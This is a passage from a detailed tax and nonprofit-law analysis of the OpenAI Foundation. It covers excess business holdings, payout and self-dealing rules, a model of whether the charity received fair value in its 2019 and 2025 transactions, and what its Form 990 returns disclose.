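Selling six percentage points of its ordinary shares would not bring the Foundation under the limit. The Treasury normally measures voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock gives it 100 percent of that power. The Foundation would have to give up most of it, which would be much harder than selling shares because OpenAI agreed to preserve that power after talks with two attorneys general.

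Under the 35 percent exception, the Foundation could keep its whole 26 percent stake if an unrelated company such as Microsoft controlled OpenAI Group, but not if the Foundation controlled it.

OpenAI would have one good argument against applying section 4943's 20 percent limit, which doesn't cover a "functionally related business", meaning one that itself furthers the foundation's exempt purpose. If selling ChatGPT is charitable, the limit doesn't apply. Eldar and Ørberg write that business planners interpret "related" very broadly in this context, and that OpenAI's nonprofit could treat revenue from ChatGPT as related to its mission. The IRS might well disagree, since it took a much narrower view of Yorba's free software.

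The Foundation could also claim the exception for program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly to advance its charitable purpose, such as low-interest loans for affordable housing. But the income from these investments has to be incidental, and the Foundation expects its shares to pay for many billions of dollars of grants.

### Self-dealing, payouts and the tax on investment income

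Public charities may do business with their insiders at a fair price. Section 4941 bars private foundations from most sales, loans and leases with "disqualified persons", who include their directors, even if the foundation gets a good deal. KJK notes that this applies even to a foundation selling stock to get under the ownership limit, with a narrow exception for sales during the administration of an estate. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it couldn't sell its excess shares to one of its directors, though it could still pay reasonable salaries.

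The ban on self-dealing can also cover deals by a company that the foundation controls. If Altman and other disqualified persons held more than 35 percent of the votes in Helion, a $500 million investment by OpenAI Group could be self-dealing even at a fair valuation. The initial tax is 10 percent of the amount, here $50 million, for each year until the parties undo the deal.

Under section 4942, a private foundation must also pay out at least 5 percent of the value of its assets each year, not counting assets it uses directly in its charitable work. JD Supra's *Show Me the Money* explains that this rule is partly meant to discourage foundations from holding stakes in private companies that can't pay them enough cash. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall.

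Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation granted in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had held its new stake for only two months by year-end.

In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend $1 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars of that, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Even if it had paid the whole $1 billion, it would have been about $7.4 billion short of the payout required of a private foundation. A private foundation has until the end of the following year to make up the difference. If it didn't, the 30 percent tax on the shortfall would be about $2.2 billion.

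To pay out $8.4 billion, the Foundation would have to sell about 1.5 percent of OpenAI Group in the first year. If the share price stayed the same and all the money came from share sales, its stake would fall from 26 percent to just over 20 percent after four years. The payout rule alone would bring its ordinary shares down almost to the ownership limit.

The section 4940 tax on investment income would matter much less. Private foundations pay 1.39 percent on dividends, interest and capital gains, while public charities usually pay nothing. If the Foundation sold $8.4 billion of shares and almost all of that was gain, it would owe about $116 million. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the rate to 10 percent for the largest foundations, and the tax on such a sale to about $835 million, but the Senate dropped the increase.

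### The Newman's Own exception

The actor Paul Newman left his food company, Newman's Own, to a private foundation when he died in 2008. The foundation owned the whole company and gave away the profits, yet section 4943 required it to sell most of its stake. Shortly before the deadline, Congress let the foundation keep the company through an exception in section 4943(g), which Eldar and Ørberg trace to the Philanthropic Enterprise Act of 2017.

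OpenAI would fail all of the main conditions:

- The foundation must own all of the company's voting stock. Investors and employees own ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, even though the Foundation alone elects the directors.
- The company must distribute all its net operating income to the foundation. OpenAI Group has other shareholders to pay and wants to reinvest what it earns.
- The company must be independent of the foundation's large donors and their families, and most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the company. Inside Philanthropy reports that every OpenAI Foundation director but one also has a vote on the company's board.

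The Foundation could fix the third problem by appointing new directors, but fixing the first two would require buying out shareholders who own almost three quarters of a company valued at $852 billion.

The exception would also be of little use to a new AI lab. The foundation would have to own the lab outright, and the lab would have to pay out its income, so it couldn't raise billions of dollars from investors or use its profits to build data centers.

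Eldar and Ørberg describe another way around the limit, which the clothing company Patagonia used. Its founder put voting control in a perpetual purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead of named people. A social welfare organization, which is tax-exempt but not a 501(c)(3), received 98 percent of the rights to the profits. The private foundation rules don't apply to either entity. An AI founder could copy this structure and still take in outside investors, but would give up the income tax deduction for a gift to charity.

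### Whether the limits should cover public charities

Congress imposed the ownership limits because it feared that donors would use foundations to control companies for their own benefit. It exempted public charities, partly on the theory that a charity that depends on many donors has to answer to them. That theory fits the OpenAI Foundation poorly, because nearly all its money is in one company, most of its directors also run that company, and small donors have almost no influence over it.

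The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics contrast the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. The OpenAI Foundation's concentration in OpenAI stock is also risky, because if the share price fell by half, the Foundation could lose more than the endowment of any American university.

Eldar and Ørberg cite contrary evidence from Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, whose research found that Danish companies owned by foundations perform well, although standard theories of corporate governance predict that they wouldn't. In *Enterprise Foundations*, Jones describes a similar optimistic case, in which a charity-controlled company can succeed for both its shareholders and the public.

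This is decent evidence that nonprofit control doesn't ruin companies, but a weaker defense of OpenAI. Founders don't choose at random which companies to give to foundations, so a company that was already strong may simply have stayed strong. Eldar and Ørberg also attribute the advantage of such holdings to steady income from well-known brands or patented medicines, which sell even in a recession. OpenAI pays no such income. A study of profits also can't show whether a charity kept its company to a social mission, which is what OpenAI's nonprofit promised to do.

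European foundations are subject to rules that don't apply to American public charities. In most European countries, supervisors can remove a foundation's directors. The foundation also has a duty to collect a reasonable income from its company and to spend a reasonable amount on its mission. Swedish courts have set that spending at 80 percent of the foundation's net return. Denmark requires at least a third of the board to be independent of the founder.

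OpenAI might satisfy some of these rules without changing much, because Altman is the only founder on its board and 80 percent of a very small income is a small sum. An American rule based on the value of a foundation's assets is much harder to meet when the company pays no dividends.

Eldar and Ørberg think US law is too strict on private foundations when the companies they own exist to fund good works, and too lenient on public charities when outside investors share ownership of a company with a social mission. They would focus less on founders and donors and more on investors with a stake in the subsidiary. They also admit that an independent board may not be enough, since they think Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to back down in 2023.

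Extending the 20 percent limit to charities like OpenAI's would shift power from the charity to the investors, which would make things worse if the danger is that investors have too much power. A payout requirement is a better fit, because the Foundation could meet it by selling ordinary shares while keeping its Class N stock. Congress could also require, as the Newman's Own exception does, that most of the foundation's directors have no position at the company.

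The main argument against a payout requirement is that the Foundation might do more good by waiting. If OpenAI's shares rose by 20 percent a year, stock that the Foundation could sell for $1 billion today would be worth about $2.5 billion in five years. But the Foundation says it wants to protect society from the risks of AI, including biological threats, and a grant for that purpose does much less good if it comes too late.

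## Whether the charity received fair value for what it transferred

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from two transactions, the 2019 transfer of assets to the capped-profit company and the 2025 recapitalization. If the charity received less than fair value in either one, the shortfall went to the company's other owners, and the rules on inurement and private benefit apply to it.

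### What tax law requires of a transfer

A public charity may sell almost anything it owns, even to an insider, at fair market value. It usually owes no tax on the gain. The Treasury defines fair market value as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither had to trade and both knew the relevant facts.

Suppose a charity sells a building worth $100 million for $60 million. If the buyer is its founder, the $40 million shortfall is inurement and an excess benefit, so the founder faces the penalty taxes. If the buyer is a stranger, the shortfall may be private benefit, although *United Cancer Council* suggests that a single bad bargain made honestly is not enough to establish it.

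News reports often called OpenAI's restructuring a conversion, but a charity can move a business into private hands in several ways:

- In a conversion, the charity itself becomes a company. The company generally has to pay the fair market value of the charity's assets to another charity, as Beaty explains. When Blue Cross of California converted in the 1990s, two new foundations received more than $3 billion.
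- In an asset sale, the charity survives and receives the price itself. Its dissolution clause then covers the money as it covered the assets.
- In an exchange of interests, the charity still owns part of the same business but on different terms. No cash has to change hands, so an outsider can judge the price only by valuing both the old claim and the new one.

OpenAI's 2019 deal resembled an asset sale paid for in equity, and its 2025 deal was an exchange of interests. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the 2025 deal was not "a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". This argument helped OpenAI respond to the petitioners, whose examples from the 1990s relied on a California statute about health facilities. The distinction makes little difference to the tax question, because a charity can lose money in an exchange as easily as in a sale.

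### The 2019 transfer

According to the independent valuation that OpenAI cites, the nonprofit's capped stake alone was worth as much as the assets it transferred, so its residual stake, the right to everything above the caps, was in addition to fair value.

Investors don't usually give away something extra, but they may have agreed to the residual because in 2019 it looked too remote to be worth arguing about. Or the residual may have compensated the nonprofit for things the valuation left out, such as a research team that was already working together. The nonprofit didn't own its employees, but a buyer would have paid for the chance to keep them.

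Later events prove little about whether the 2019 price was fair, because the law requires a transfer to be valued as of the day it takes place. The terms of Microsoft's $1 billion investment, made four months after OpenAI announced the new company, would be a better check, but OpenAI's letter doesn't compare the 2019 price with those terms.

The nonprofit's own accounts don't help establish fair value either. Hetzner reported that the nonprofit's return for 2023 showed net assets of $21 million, and called this the absolute minimum a company would have to pay in a conversion. Investors had recently valued the business at $157 billion. The reported net assets were about 0.01 percent of that, so the accounts can't have included a realistic price for the residual stake.

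OpenAI counts the residual as part of what the charity received in 2019. If the charity gave it up in 2025 for less than it was worth, the 2019 deal would be a poor defense, however careful the valuer was.

### What changed hands in 2025

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares three versions of the nonprofit's financial stake. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had the right to all profits above the caps and, according to 2023 press reports, about 2 percent of the equity. Under OpenAI's original plan, the nonprofit would reportedly have received about $30 billion of shares and lost control. It ended up with 26 percent of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and the warrant.

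Most of the improvement on the original plan came from a larger share of the company. In January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion, so $30 billion would have been about 9 percent of the company. The same share would have been worth about $44 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

Jones predicted in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft would pay generously, because OpenAI had praised its own technology too much to offer a low price. If press reports were accurate, the first offer was lower than he expected, but the final one came closer to his prediction.

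A better offer to the nonprofit is not necessarily a fair one, because fairness depends on what the nonprofit already owned. thezvi compares the nonprofit to someone who talks a mugger down to taking half their money.

### The old claim compared with the new shares

A simple model shows what that comparison depends on. It assumes that the private owners together could receive at most $272 billion, Matt Levine's estimate, and that the nonprofit gets 2 percent of the money until the private owners reach that limit and everything afterward. The model treats the company's value as a single sum that the owners divide at once, and it leaves out the warrant for now.

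If the company is worth *V* billion dollars and the private owners have reached their caps, the old claim is worth *V* − 272. The new shares are worth 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* is 272 ÷ 0.74, or about $368 billion.

| Company value | Old claim | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $5 billion | $65 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
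| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity's shares are worth more than its old claim if the company does badly, and less if it does well. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the charity gave up $98 billion.

That figure could easily be wrong, because the true caps are not fully public. Not For Private Gain says a full assessment is impossible without them. The exchange would have been even at $500 billion if the caps had totaled $370 billion instead of $272 billion.

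Microsoft's $92 billion cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the increases compounded and Levine's total included the original $92 billion, four increases would have brought that total to about $371 billion. Ten would have brought it to about $750 billion, and the old claim would then have been worth more than what the charity received only if the company was worth over $1 trillion. This overstates the effect, because money paid in ten years is worth less than money paid now. Still, whether the charity lost $98 billion or roughly nothing may depend on the terms in a footnote to a Microsoft memo.

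The model also treats the company's value as certain, which is unfair to the old claim. The $500 billion was an average over very different futures, and the caps kept private owners from sharing in the best of them. Here are two gambles that are each worth $500 billion on average:

| Gamble | Old claim, $272 billion caps | Old claim, $750 billion caps | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
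| Even chance of $1 trillion or nothing | $364 billion | $125 billion | $130 billion |
| One chance in ten of $5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $473 billion | $425 billion | $130 billion |

OpenAI was a less extreme gamble than the one in the bottom row because it already had a large business. But the more of its value that came from a small chance of enormous profits, the more the nonprofit gave up, even if the caps were much higher than Levine thought.

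### The case that the exchange was still worth it

OpenAI's best answer is that the company would have been weaker under the old structure, so the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth less. Many investors had refused to invest while the caps existed, and a lab that can't buy computing power falls behind. With $272 billion of caps, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $130 billion if the company were worth $402 billion. So if keeping the old structure would have cut OpenAI's value by more than a fifth, the charity gained from the exchange, at least in the model without uncertainty.

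A loss of a fifth is quite believable for a company that needed tens of billions of dollars from outsiders. But OpenAI has published no such estimate, and thezvi's alternative, lifting the cap only for new investors, might have avoided the loss. thezvi also doubts that the earlier investors would have demanded refunds, because they bought in at valuations under $200 billion and their stakes had since multiplied in value.

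The warrant makes up some of the difference. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, which yields more equity the further the share price is above that price when the warrant expires after 15 years. The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold by then, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the warrant to pay anything, whereas in the basic model the old claim becomes worth more than the new stake at a company value of $368 billion.

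The warrant still has value today. The charity's tax return valued its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot. Subtracting that from the $98 billion leaves a shortfall of about $71 billion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's deadline also gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

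OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). A public version of the filing would normally describe the warrant and might also describe the old caps.

### Critics' figures

thezvi estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for over $500 billion. The higher figure is impossible at the October 2025 valuation. Even if the nonprofit had owned the entire $500 billion company beforehand, it would have lost only $370 billion by ending up with 26 percent. thezvi was partly thinking of a future listing at $1 trillion, where the simple model gives a loss of $468 billion.

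Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports a more modest version of the argument from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi. He argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. This is closer to the model's result, which is about 46 percent with Levine's caps and a company worth $500 billion, before allowing for uncertainty.

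The Midas Project says the public gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". It quotes Brockman's earlier promise that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go to the world. The journalist Garrison Lovely used an economist's assumptions about advanced AI to value the company at $30.9 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the profit caps. thezvi calls that calculation "deeply silly", though he thinks the nonprofit was robbed.

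Microsoft's position is easier to value. It exchanged a claim that could pay at most $105 billion, before the annual increases, for shares worth about $135 billion. Unless the annual increases or the gains from restructuring explain the difference, at least $30 billion came from the other owners, most likely the nonprofit, which owned whatever was left above the caps. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out that Microsoft could block the restructuring, so it was well placed to ask for the extra value.

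OpenAI's audited accounts show a $41.55 billion loss in 2025 from changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability, according to Quartz (2026). This is the company's loss, not the charity's, and it probably reflects the rising value of investors' claims on the company. Those claims would have risen with OpenAI's valuation even if the charity had received a fair price, so the loss does not show that the charity was underpaid.

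The tax consequences of any shortfall depend on who gained from it. Brockman's gain would be easier to tax than Microsoft's because he was a disqualified person at the time. He holds about 3.5 percent of the company, so if the private owners gained $98 billion in proportion to their shares, he received about $4.7 billion. The real figure could be very different because the caps varied between holders.

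### Control and Musk's bid

The model values only the claim on profits, but buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Hetzner that the nonprofit should get 20 percent of the company's value if it gave up control. That was just over $30 billion in late 2024 and would have been $100 billion in October 2025.

In February 2025 Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI was still planning to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares reportedly worth about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. The petitioners cited his offer to California's attorney general as evidence of what the charity's assets were worth.

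OpenAI's lawyers called the offer a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor". They added that even a sincere offer would have been irrelevant, because the nonprofit was going to stay in control. If the charity keeps control, nobody owes it a premium for control.

There were good reasons to doubt Musk's sincerity. He owned a rival lab, and his lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. An offer made to obstruct a deal is weak evidence of fair market value, which is based on what a willing buyer would pay. Musk's bid also set a single price for control and the claim on profits together. If control was worth Weissman's 20 percent of a $340 billion company, or $68 billion, Musk was offering only $29 billion for the claim on profits, almost exactly what OpenAI reportedly had in mind. But in the simple model, the claim on profits alone was worth $68 billion,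 which would leave $29 billion for control.

Musk's bid helps OpenAI's case more than its lawyers suggested. If his offer was a fair price, the charity did better than that eight months later. The bid was about 29 percent of the company's reported value at the time, and the same percentage of its later $500 billion value would be $143 billion. The nonprofit's shares and warrant were together worth about $157 billion, using the charity's year-end figure for the warrant, and the nonprofit also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

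OpenAI's reply about control is right that no outsider acquired it, but the nonprofit did give some of it up. Not For Private Gain describes its old power as "management-level" control over the whole business, which went well beyond its present rights. Two other losses are more specific:

- Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. While the Foundation has 26 percent of the votes, this would take about 90 percent of everyone else's. The protection weakens if the Foundation sells shares to pay for grants.
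- The nonprofit no longer has a reserved right to govern artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's license used to exclude that technology, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market.

The reserved right is very hard to price, but a commercial partner would surely have paid to get rid of it. If the nonprofit gave up even a tenth of what Weissman thinks control was worth, it should have received another $10 billion. The reply about control also doesn't address the residual claim on profits, which accounts for all of the $98 billion shortfall in the model.

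### Who checked the price

OpenAI says the nonprofit's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Andrew Steinberg told Beaty that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision and often defer to the board if no director stood to gain. Altman reportedly took no equity. But most of the directors also sat on the new company's board, so they were not negotiating only for the charity.

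Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis and outside lawyers for her own review of the deal. One of her three stated aims was that the deal should treat the nonprofit fairly in financial terms. After more than a year of review, she did not object. This is the best public evidence that the price was defensible, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes no valuation from Moelis, and nearly all the commitments it lists concern control, safety and access to technology.

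California relied more heavily on OpenAI's word. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and wrote that it was relying "solely" on what OpenAI had told it. The state did obtain something of financial value for the charity by requiring the company to give it reasonable access to the company's research, products and staff without charge.

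Neither state settled the federal tax question. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates thought details of the deal could revive worries about misuse of the charitable exemption. To prove that the nonprofit got too little, the IRS would need its own valuation of the old residual claim. That could be difficult, since its experts in *Caracci* could not convincingly value three home health agencies.

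## What the annual tax returns show

The nonprofit's old claim on OpenAI's profits is hard to value, and the nonprofit's tax returns don't include a value for it. The 2024 return listed total assets of $14.7 million, nearly all of it cash, and no investments. Sam Altman signed that return on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the nonprofit had exchanged its claim for shares that OpenAI valued at $130 billion. The return didn't have to mention the exchange because it covered 2024, but someone relying on it couldn't have known that the nonprofit was about to become the richest charity in the country.

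### Form 990 and who can read it

Form 990 is the annual return that all but the smallest public charities file with the IRS. These parts matter most for a hybrid lab:

- Parts I and III describe the charity's mission and what it did that year.
- Part VI covers governance, including how many directors are independent and whether the charity has joint ventures with taxable companies.
- Schedule A calculates public support, which decides whether the organization is a public charity.
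- Schedule J covers the pay of directors, officers and other senior people, including pay from related companies.
- Schedule L lists loans, grants and business deals between the charity and its insiders.
- Schedule R lists related companies and partnerships and the charity's dealings with them.

Anyone may ask a charity for a copy of its return, but a public charity may remove its donors' names first. Outsiders therefore can't check who gave the $5 million that OpenAI's nonprofit received in 2023, although its public charity status depends partly on who its donors are.

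A deal that a charity makes in January may not appear in its public tax returns for 22 months. A charity that uses the calendar year has to file by mid-May of the following year but can get an extension to mid-November. OpenAI signed its two most recent available returns on November 13, 2024, and November 17, 2025.

The penalty for a late, incomplete or incorrect return is small. Section 6652 sets it at $20 a day, up to $10,000 or 5 percent of the charity's gross receipts, whichever is less. A charity with receipts above $1 million pays $100 a day, up to $50,000. These amounts rise with inflation and depend on receipts, not assets. OpenAI's nonprofit had receipts of $691,271 in 2024, so a faulty return for that year would have cost it little more than $10,000.

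An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, and a willful false statement about something material is a felony that carries up to three years in prison. A charity that files no return for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

### OpenAI's figures

The table combines OpenAI's returns for 2023 and 2024 with news reports about its return for 2025. A dash means the figure does not appear in any of these sources.

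| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $44,485 | $5.4 million | $691,271 | – |
| Assets at year-end | $18.8 million | $22.7 million | $14.7 million | about $167 billion |
| Grants | $363,333 | $2.6 million | $7.6 million | about $41 million |
| Officers and directors paid by the charity | – | 2 | 1 | – |
| Officers and directors, including former ones, paid by related companies | – | 4 | 12 | – |
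| Related entities | – | 6 | 13 | – |

Until 2025 the nonprofit was tiny. Its only employee in 2024 was its treasurer, Chris Clark, who worked for it ten hours a week and received $12,933. That supports Satya Nadella's testimony that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. He also testified that he knew of no grants, but the nonprofit gave away more than $10 million in 2023 and 2024.

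Most of that money funded AI safety research. In 2024, about $4.9 million of the $7.6 million went to "superalignment" grants, mainly to universities, for work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Another $1.3 million went to an AI safety fund and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The 2023 grants were more varied, including $395,000 to New York University for journalism ethics and several awards for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave.

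The number of related entities more than doubled in 2024 because OpenAI added subsidiaries, mostly in other countries. OpenAI did not fill in the Schedule R columns for the charity's percentage ownership of each entity and its share of the entity's income and assets.

### The change in the mission statement

On its 2023 return, OpenAI described its mission as building "general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity", and added that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On its 2024 return, OpenAI said its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It dropped the word "safely", the phrase about financial return, and a sentence about distributing the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible.

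OpenAI gave no reason on the return for the shorter mission statement. It reported a significant change to its governing documents but described only the nonprofit's new name. OpenAI's public charter has used almost the same words as the shorter mission since 2018, so whoever prepared the return may have copied the public version.

The omission of the word "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI stopped caring about safety. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears later in the same return, in a passage about the board's safety committee, and over 80% of that year's grants went to safety research.

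The phrase about financial return matters more for tax purposes, and it doesn't appear anywhere in the 2024 return. OpenAI had told the IRS something similar in 2016, but by the time Altman signed the 2024 return, the company had investors with uncapped shares, so removing the phrase made the description more accurate. The removal broke no rule, because a charity may earn a profit and because its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, sets its legal purpose. But anyone arguing that OpenAI has drifted from its original mission can now cite the change in wording.

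### What OpenAI told the IRS about control

On Form 990, a charity that takes part in a joint venture with a taxable company must state whether it followed a written policy to protect its exemption. OpenAI answered yes for both years, but wrote in the explanation attached to each return that it "does not have a written joint venture policy". The two answers are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI thought the venture's own contracts were enough.

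The explanation lists four safeguards. The charity controlled the subsidiaries, their governing documents put the charity's purposes ahead of profit, and all contracts with the charity had to be on arm's-length terms or terms more favorable to the charity. The first three closely follow what the IRS approved in its 1998 ruling on hospitals. The fourth was a structure in which "activities of the for-profit subsidiaries would not flow through to the Organization".

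That last claim matters to whether the exemption rules treated the charity as selling ChatGPT itself before October 2025. Darryll Jones treats the venture as a partnership. Schedule R partly supports him, because OpenAI listed both the holding entity and the operating company, OpenAI Global, there as partnerships. But OpenAI also listed a taxable corporation, OAI Corporation, directly under the holding entity. If the holding entity owned its share of the operating company through OAI Corporation, the business would normally have counted as the corporation's and not the charity's. The exemption would then have been safer, at least in 2023 and 2024, than Jones's analysis suggests.

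OpenAI's claim that none of the operating company's activities flowed through to the charity is hard to reconcile with other parts of its tax returns. OpenAI marked the charity's management company, which the IRS treats as part of the charity, as the operating company's general or managing partner. It also listed the operating company's early work on the video model Sora and the free release of a reasoning model, o1-mini, among the charity's own accomplishments for 2024. The year before, it had listed GPT-4 and free access to ChatGPT.

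OpenAI also answered no, in both years, when the form asked whether the charity had a "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13), the rule under which a charity can be taxed on rent and royalties from a subsidiary. For the partnerships, that answer can be consistent with OpenAI's claim to control them, because the right to manage a partnership doesn't count as control under this rule. The answer is harder to explain for OpenAI LLC, because voting power does count for a corporation. OpenAI listed OpenAI LLC as a taxable corporation directly controlled by the charity's management company.

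In 2023, OpenAI's charity leased facilities, equipment or other assets to the operating company for $2.4 million. Some of that rent could have been taxable if the company had been a controlled entity with an unrelated business. OpenAI reported no rental revenue, perhaps because the charity was only passing on its own costs.

### Pay, equity and insiders

Altman's reported pay, including benefits, rose from $76,001 in 2023 to $113,674 in 2024. Greg Brockman's was $264,189 in 2024, all of it from related companies. His stake of nearly $30 billion doesn't appear in the returns.

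According to a note on Schedule J, three of the people listed on OpenAI's return held "profits interests" in a related company, rights to share only in its future profits and growth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion gives an employee a 1 percent profits interest. The employee would get nothing if the owners sold the company that day, but if they later sold it for $3 billion, the employee would get 1 percent of the $2 billion increase, or $20 million. Because an immediate sale would have paid the holders nothing, OpenAI reported that the interests had a liquidation value of zero when it granted them.

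A value of zero is reasonable for income tax but not for deciding whether an insider received too much, which depends on fair market value. A right to share in a fast-growing company's future profits has value from the first day, much like a stock option. Filers are also supposed to name each person who received equity and state the amount on the form, but OpenAI left out both the names and the amounts in both years.

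The note may still help the founders a little with the rule on written intent, because OpenAI described the interests as compensation. But the note gives no names or amounts, so it would be hard to connect it to any particular grant.

The returns offer less support for the presumption that pay is reasonable. On Form 990, a charity reports whether it met much the same three conditions that the presumption requires. OpenAI answered no for its chief executive for 2023 and yes for 2024. It answered no for other officers in both years, explaining that a related company paid them. That company may have had a proper process of its own, which would matter more for Brockman because his equity came from that company.

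The outside directors' pay changed more than Altman's did. They received nothing in 2023, but in 2024 eight of them received a total of $971,226, all from related companies. Most got between $127,500 and $144,000 for about five hours a week. The business was paying the people who supervised it on the charity's behalf. The form allows independent directors to accept reasonable board fees, and OpenAI counted all eight as independent. The fees are modest for a company of OpenAI's size and probably wouldn't sway anyone rich, but the charity could have paid them itself out of its $14 million in cash.

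OpenAI reported no excess benefit transactions and no loans to or business deals with insiders in either year, so it had nothing to put on Schedule L. These answers are little evidence for or against the accusations over Altman's outside investments, because the question about business deals covers only those to which the charity itself was a party. If the operating company bought power from Helion, or shares in it, the deal wouldn't have to appear on Schedule L.

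### The 2025 return

The New York Times reported a figure of $167 billion from the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 return. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), this consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The total is nearly 12,000 times the Foundation's net assets at the start of the year, which were about $14 million.

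Almost none of the increase was new money, because the charity had reported no value for its old claim on the same business. The increase therefore can't show whether the exchange was fair.

The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, an average of at most roughly $200,000 each. In 2024 it gave 21 organizations an average of about $362,000 each. Spreading money among many small recipients is less suspicious than giving it all to a few that insiders favor, but harder to monitor.

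Grants have grown much larger since then. *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and that a spokesperson said it would use its OpenAI shares to support its mission. The return that must name the recipients of the 2026 payments may not be due until November 2027.

Some of the smaller entries in the 2025 return matter more for the tax questions than the totals that news reports concentrate on. Schedule R should show whether OpenAI Group gave the Foundation the money for its grants, which would affect the public support calculation. The question about controlled entities now covers OpenAI Group, so the answer should show whether the Foundation thinks its power to elect the company's board makes the company a controlled entity.

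### What the returns leave out

Form 990 covers the charity, so it doesn't show the company's revenue, costs or contracts. On the investors' terms, OpenAI wrote only that investors' and employees' returns were capped, and that the charity had a small investment interest and was entitled to everything above the cap, without giving any amounts. The filing at least confirms that OpenAI told the IRS about the charity's residual claim.

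Mozilla has been much more open than OpenAI. The Mozilla Foundation publishes audited accounts that include its subsidiary and have even shown the reserve for its dispute with the IRS. OpenAI's nonprofit reported on Form 990 that it made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements public only as the law required. It also reported that the group's audited accounts included it in 2023 but not in 2024, when an accountant compiled or reviewed its statements without auditing them. Mozilla's early search revenue appeared on its foundation's own return, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit reported no revenue from its programs in 2023 or 2024.

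The form also can't show whether the board's decisions served the mission. For 2023, OpenAI reported that it had conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies and kept minutes of its board meetings. The form reflects the crisis of that November only in the dates when directors and chief executives started or left, and in a payment of $3,720 to Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for ten days.

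## How often the IRS acts

Some of OpenAI's answers on its tax returns are hard to reconcile, but OpenAI has to explain them only if the IRS examines the returns. The IRS examines very few. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) counts 1,916,367 organizations exempt under section 501(c), of which 1,596,231 are charities under section 501(c)(3). In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, the IRS examined 889 returns on Form 990 and its two shorter versions.

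Tax-exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million annual returns that year, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS. The IRS therefore examined about one return in 1,700. A large charity's chance of being examined is probably higher, since many of these organizations are tiny, but the published figures don't separate them by size.

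Examinations used to be more common. Yearly percentages published by the law firm Fox Rothschild imply that the IRS examined about 2,700 of these returns in 2016, three times as many as the 889 it examined in 2025. MinistryWatch, a site that covers Christian charities, gives figures of 1,020 for 2023 and 666 for 2024. The firm's commentary, *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), calls the 2025 rise shocking, and it was the largest in a decade.

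### Two kinds of revocation

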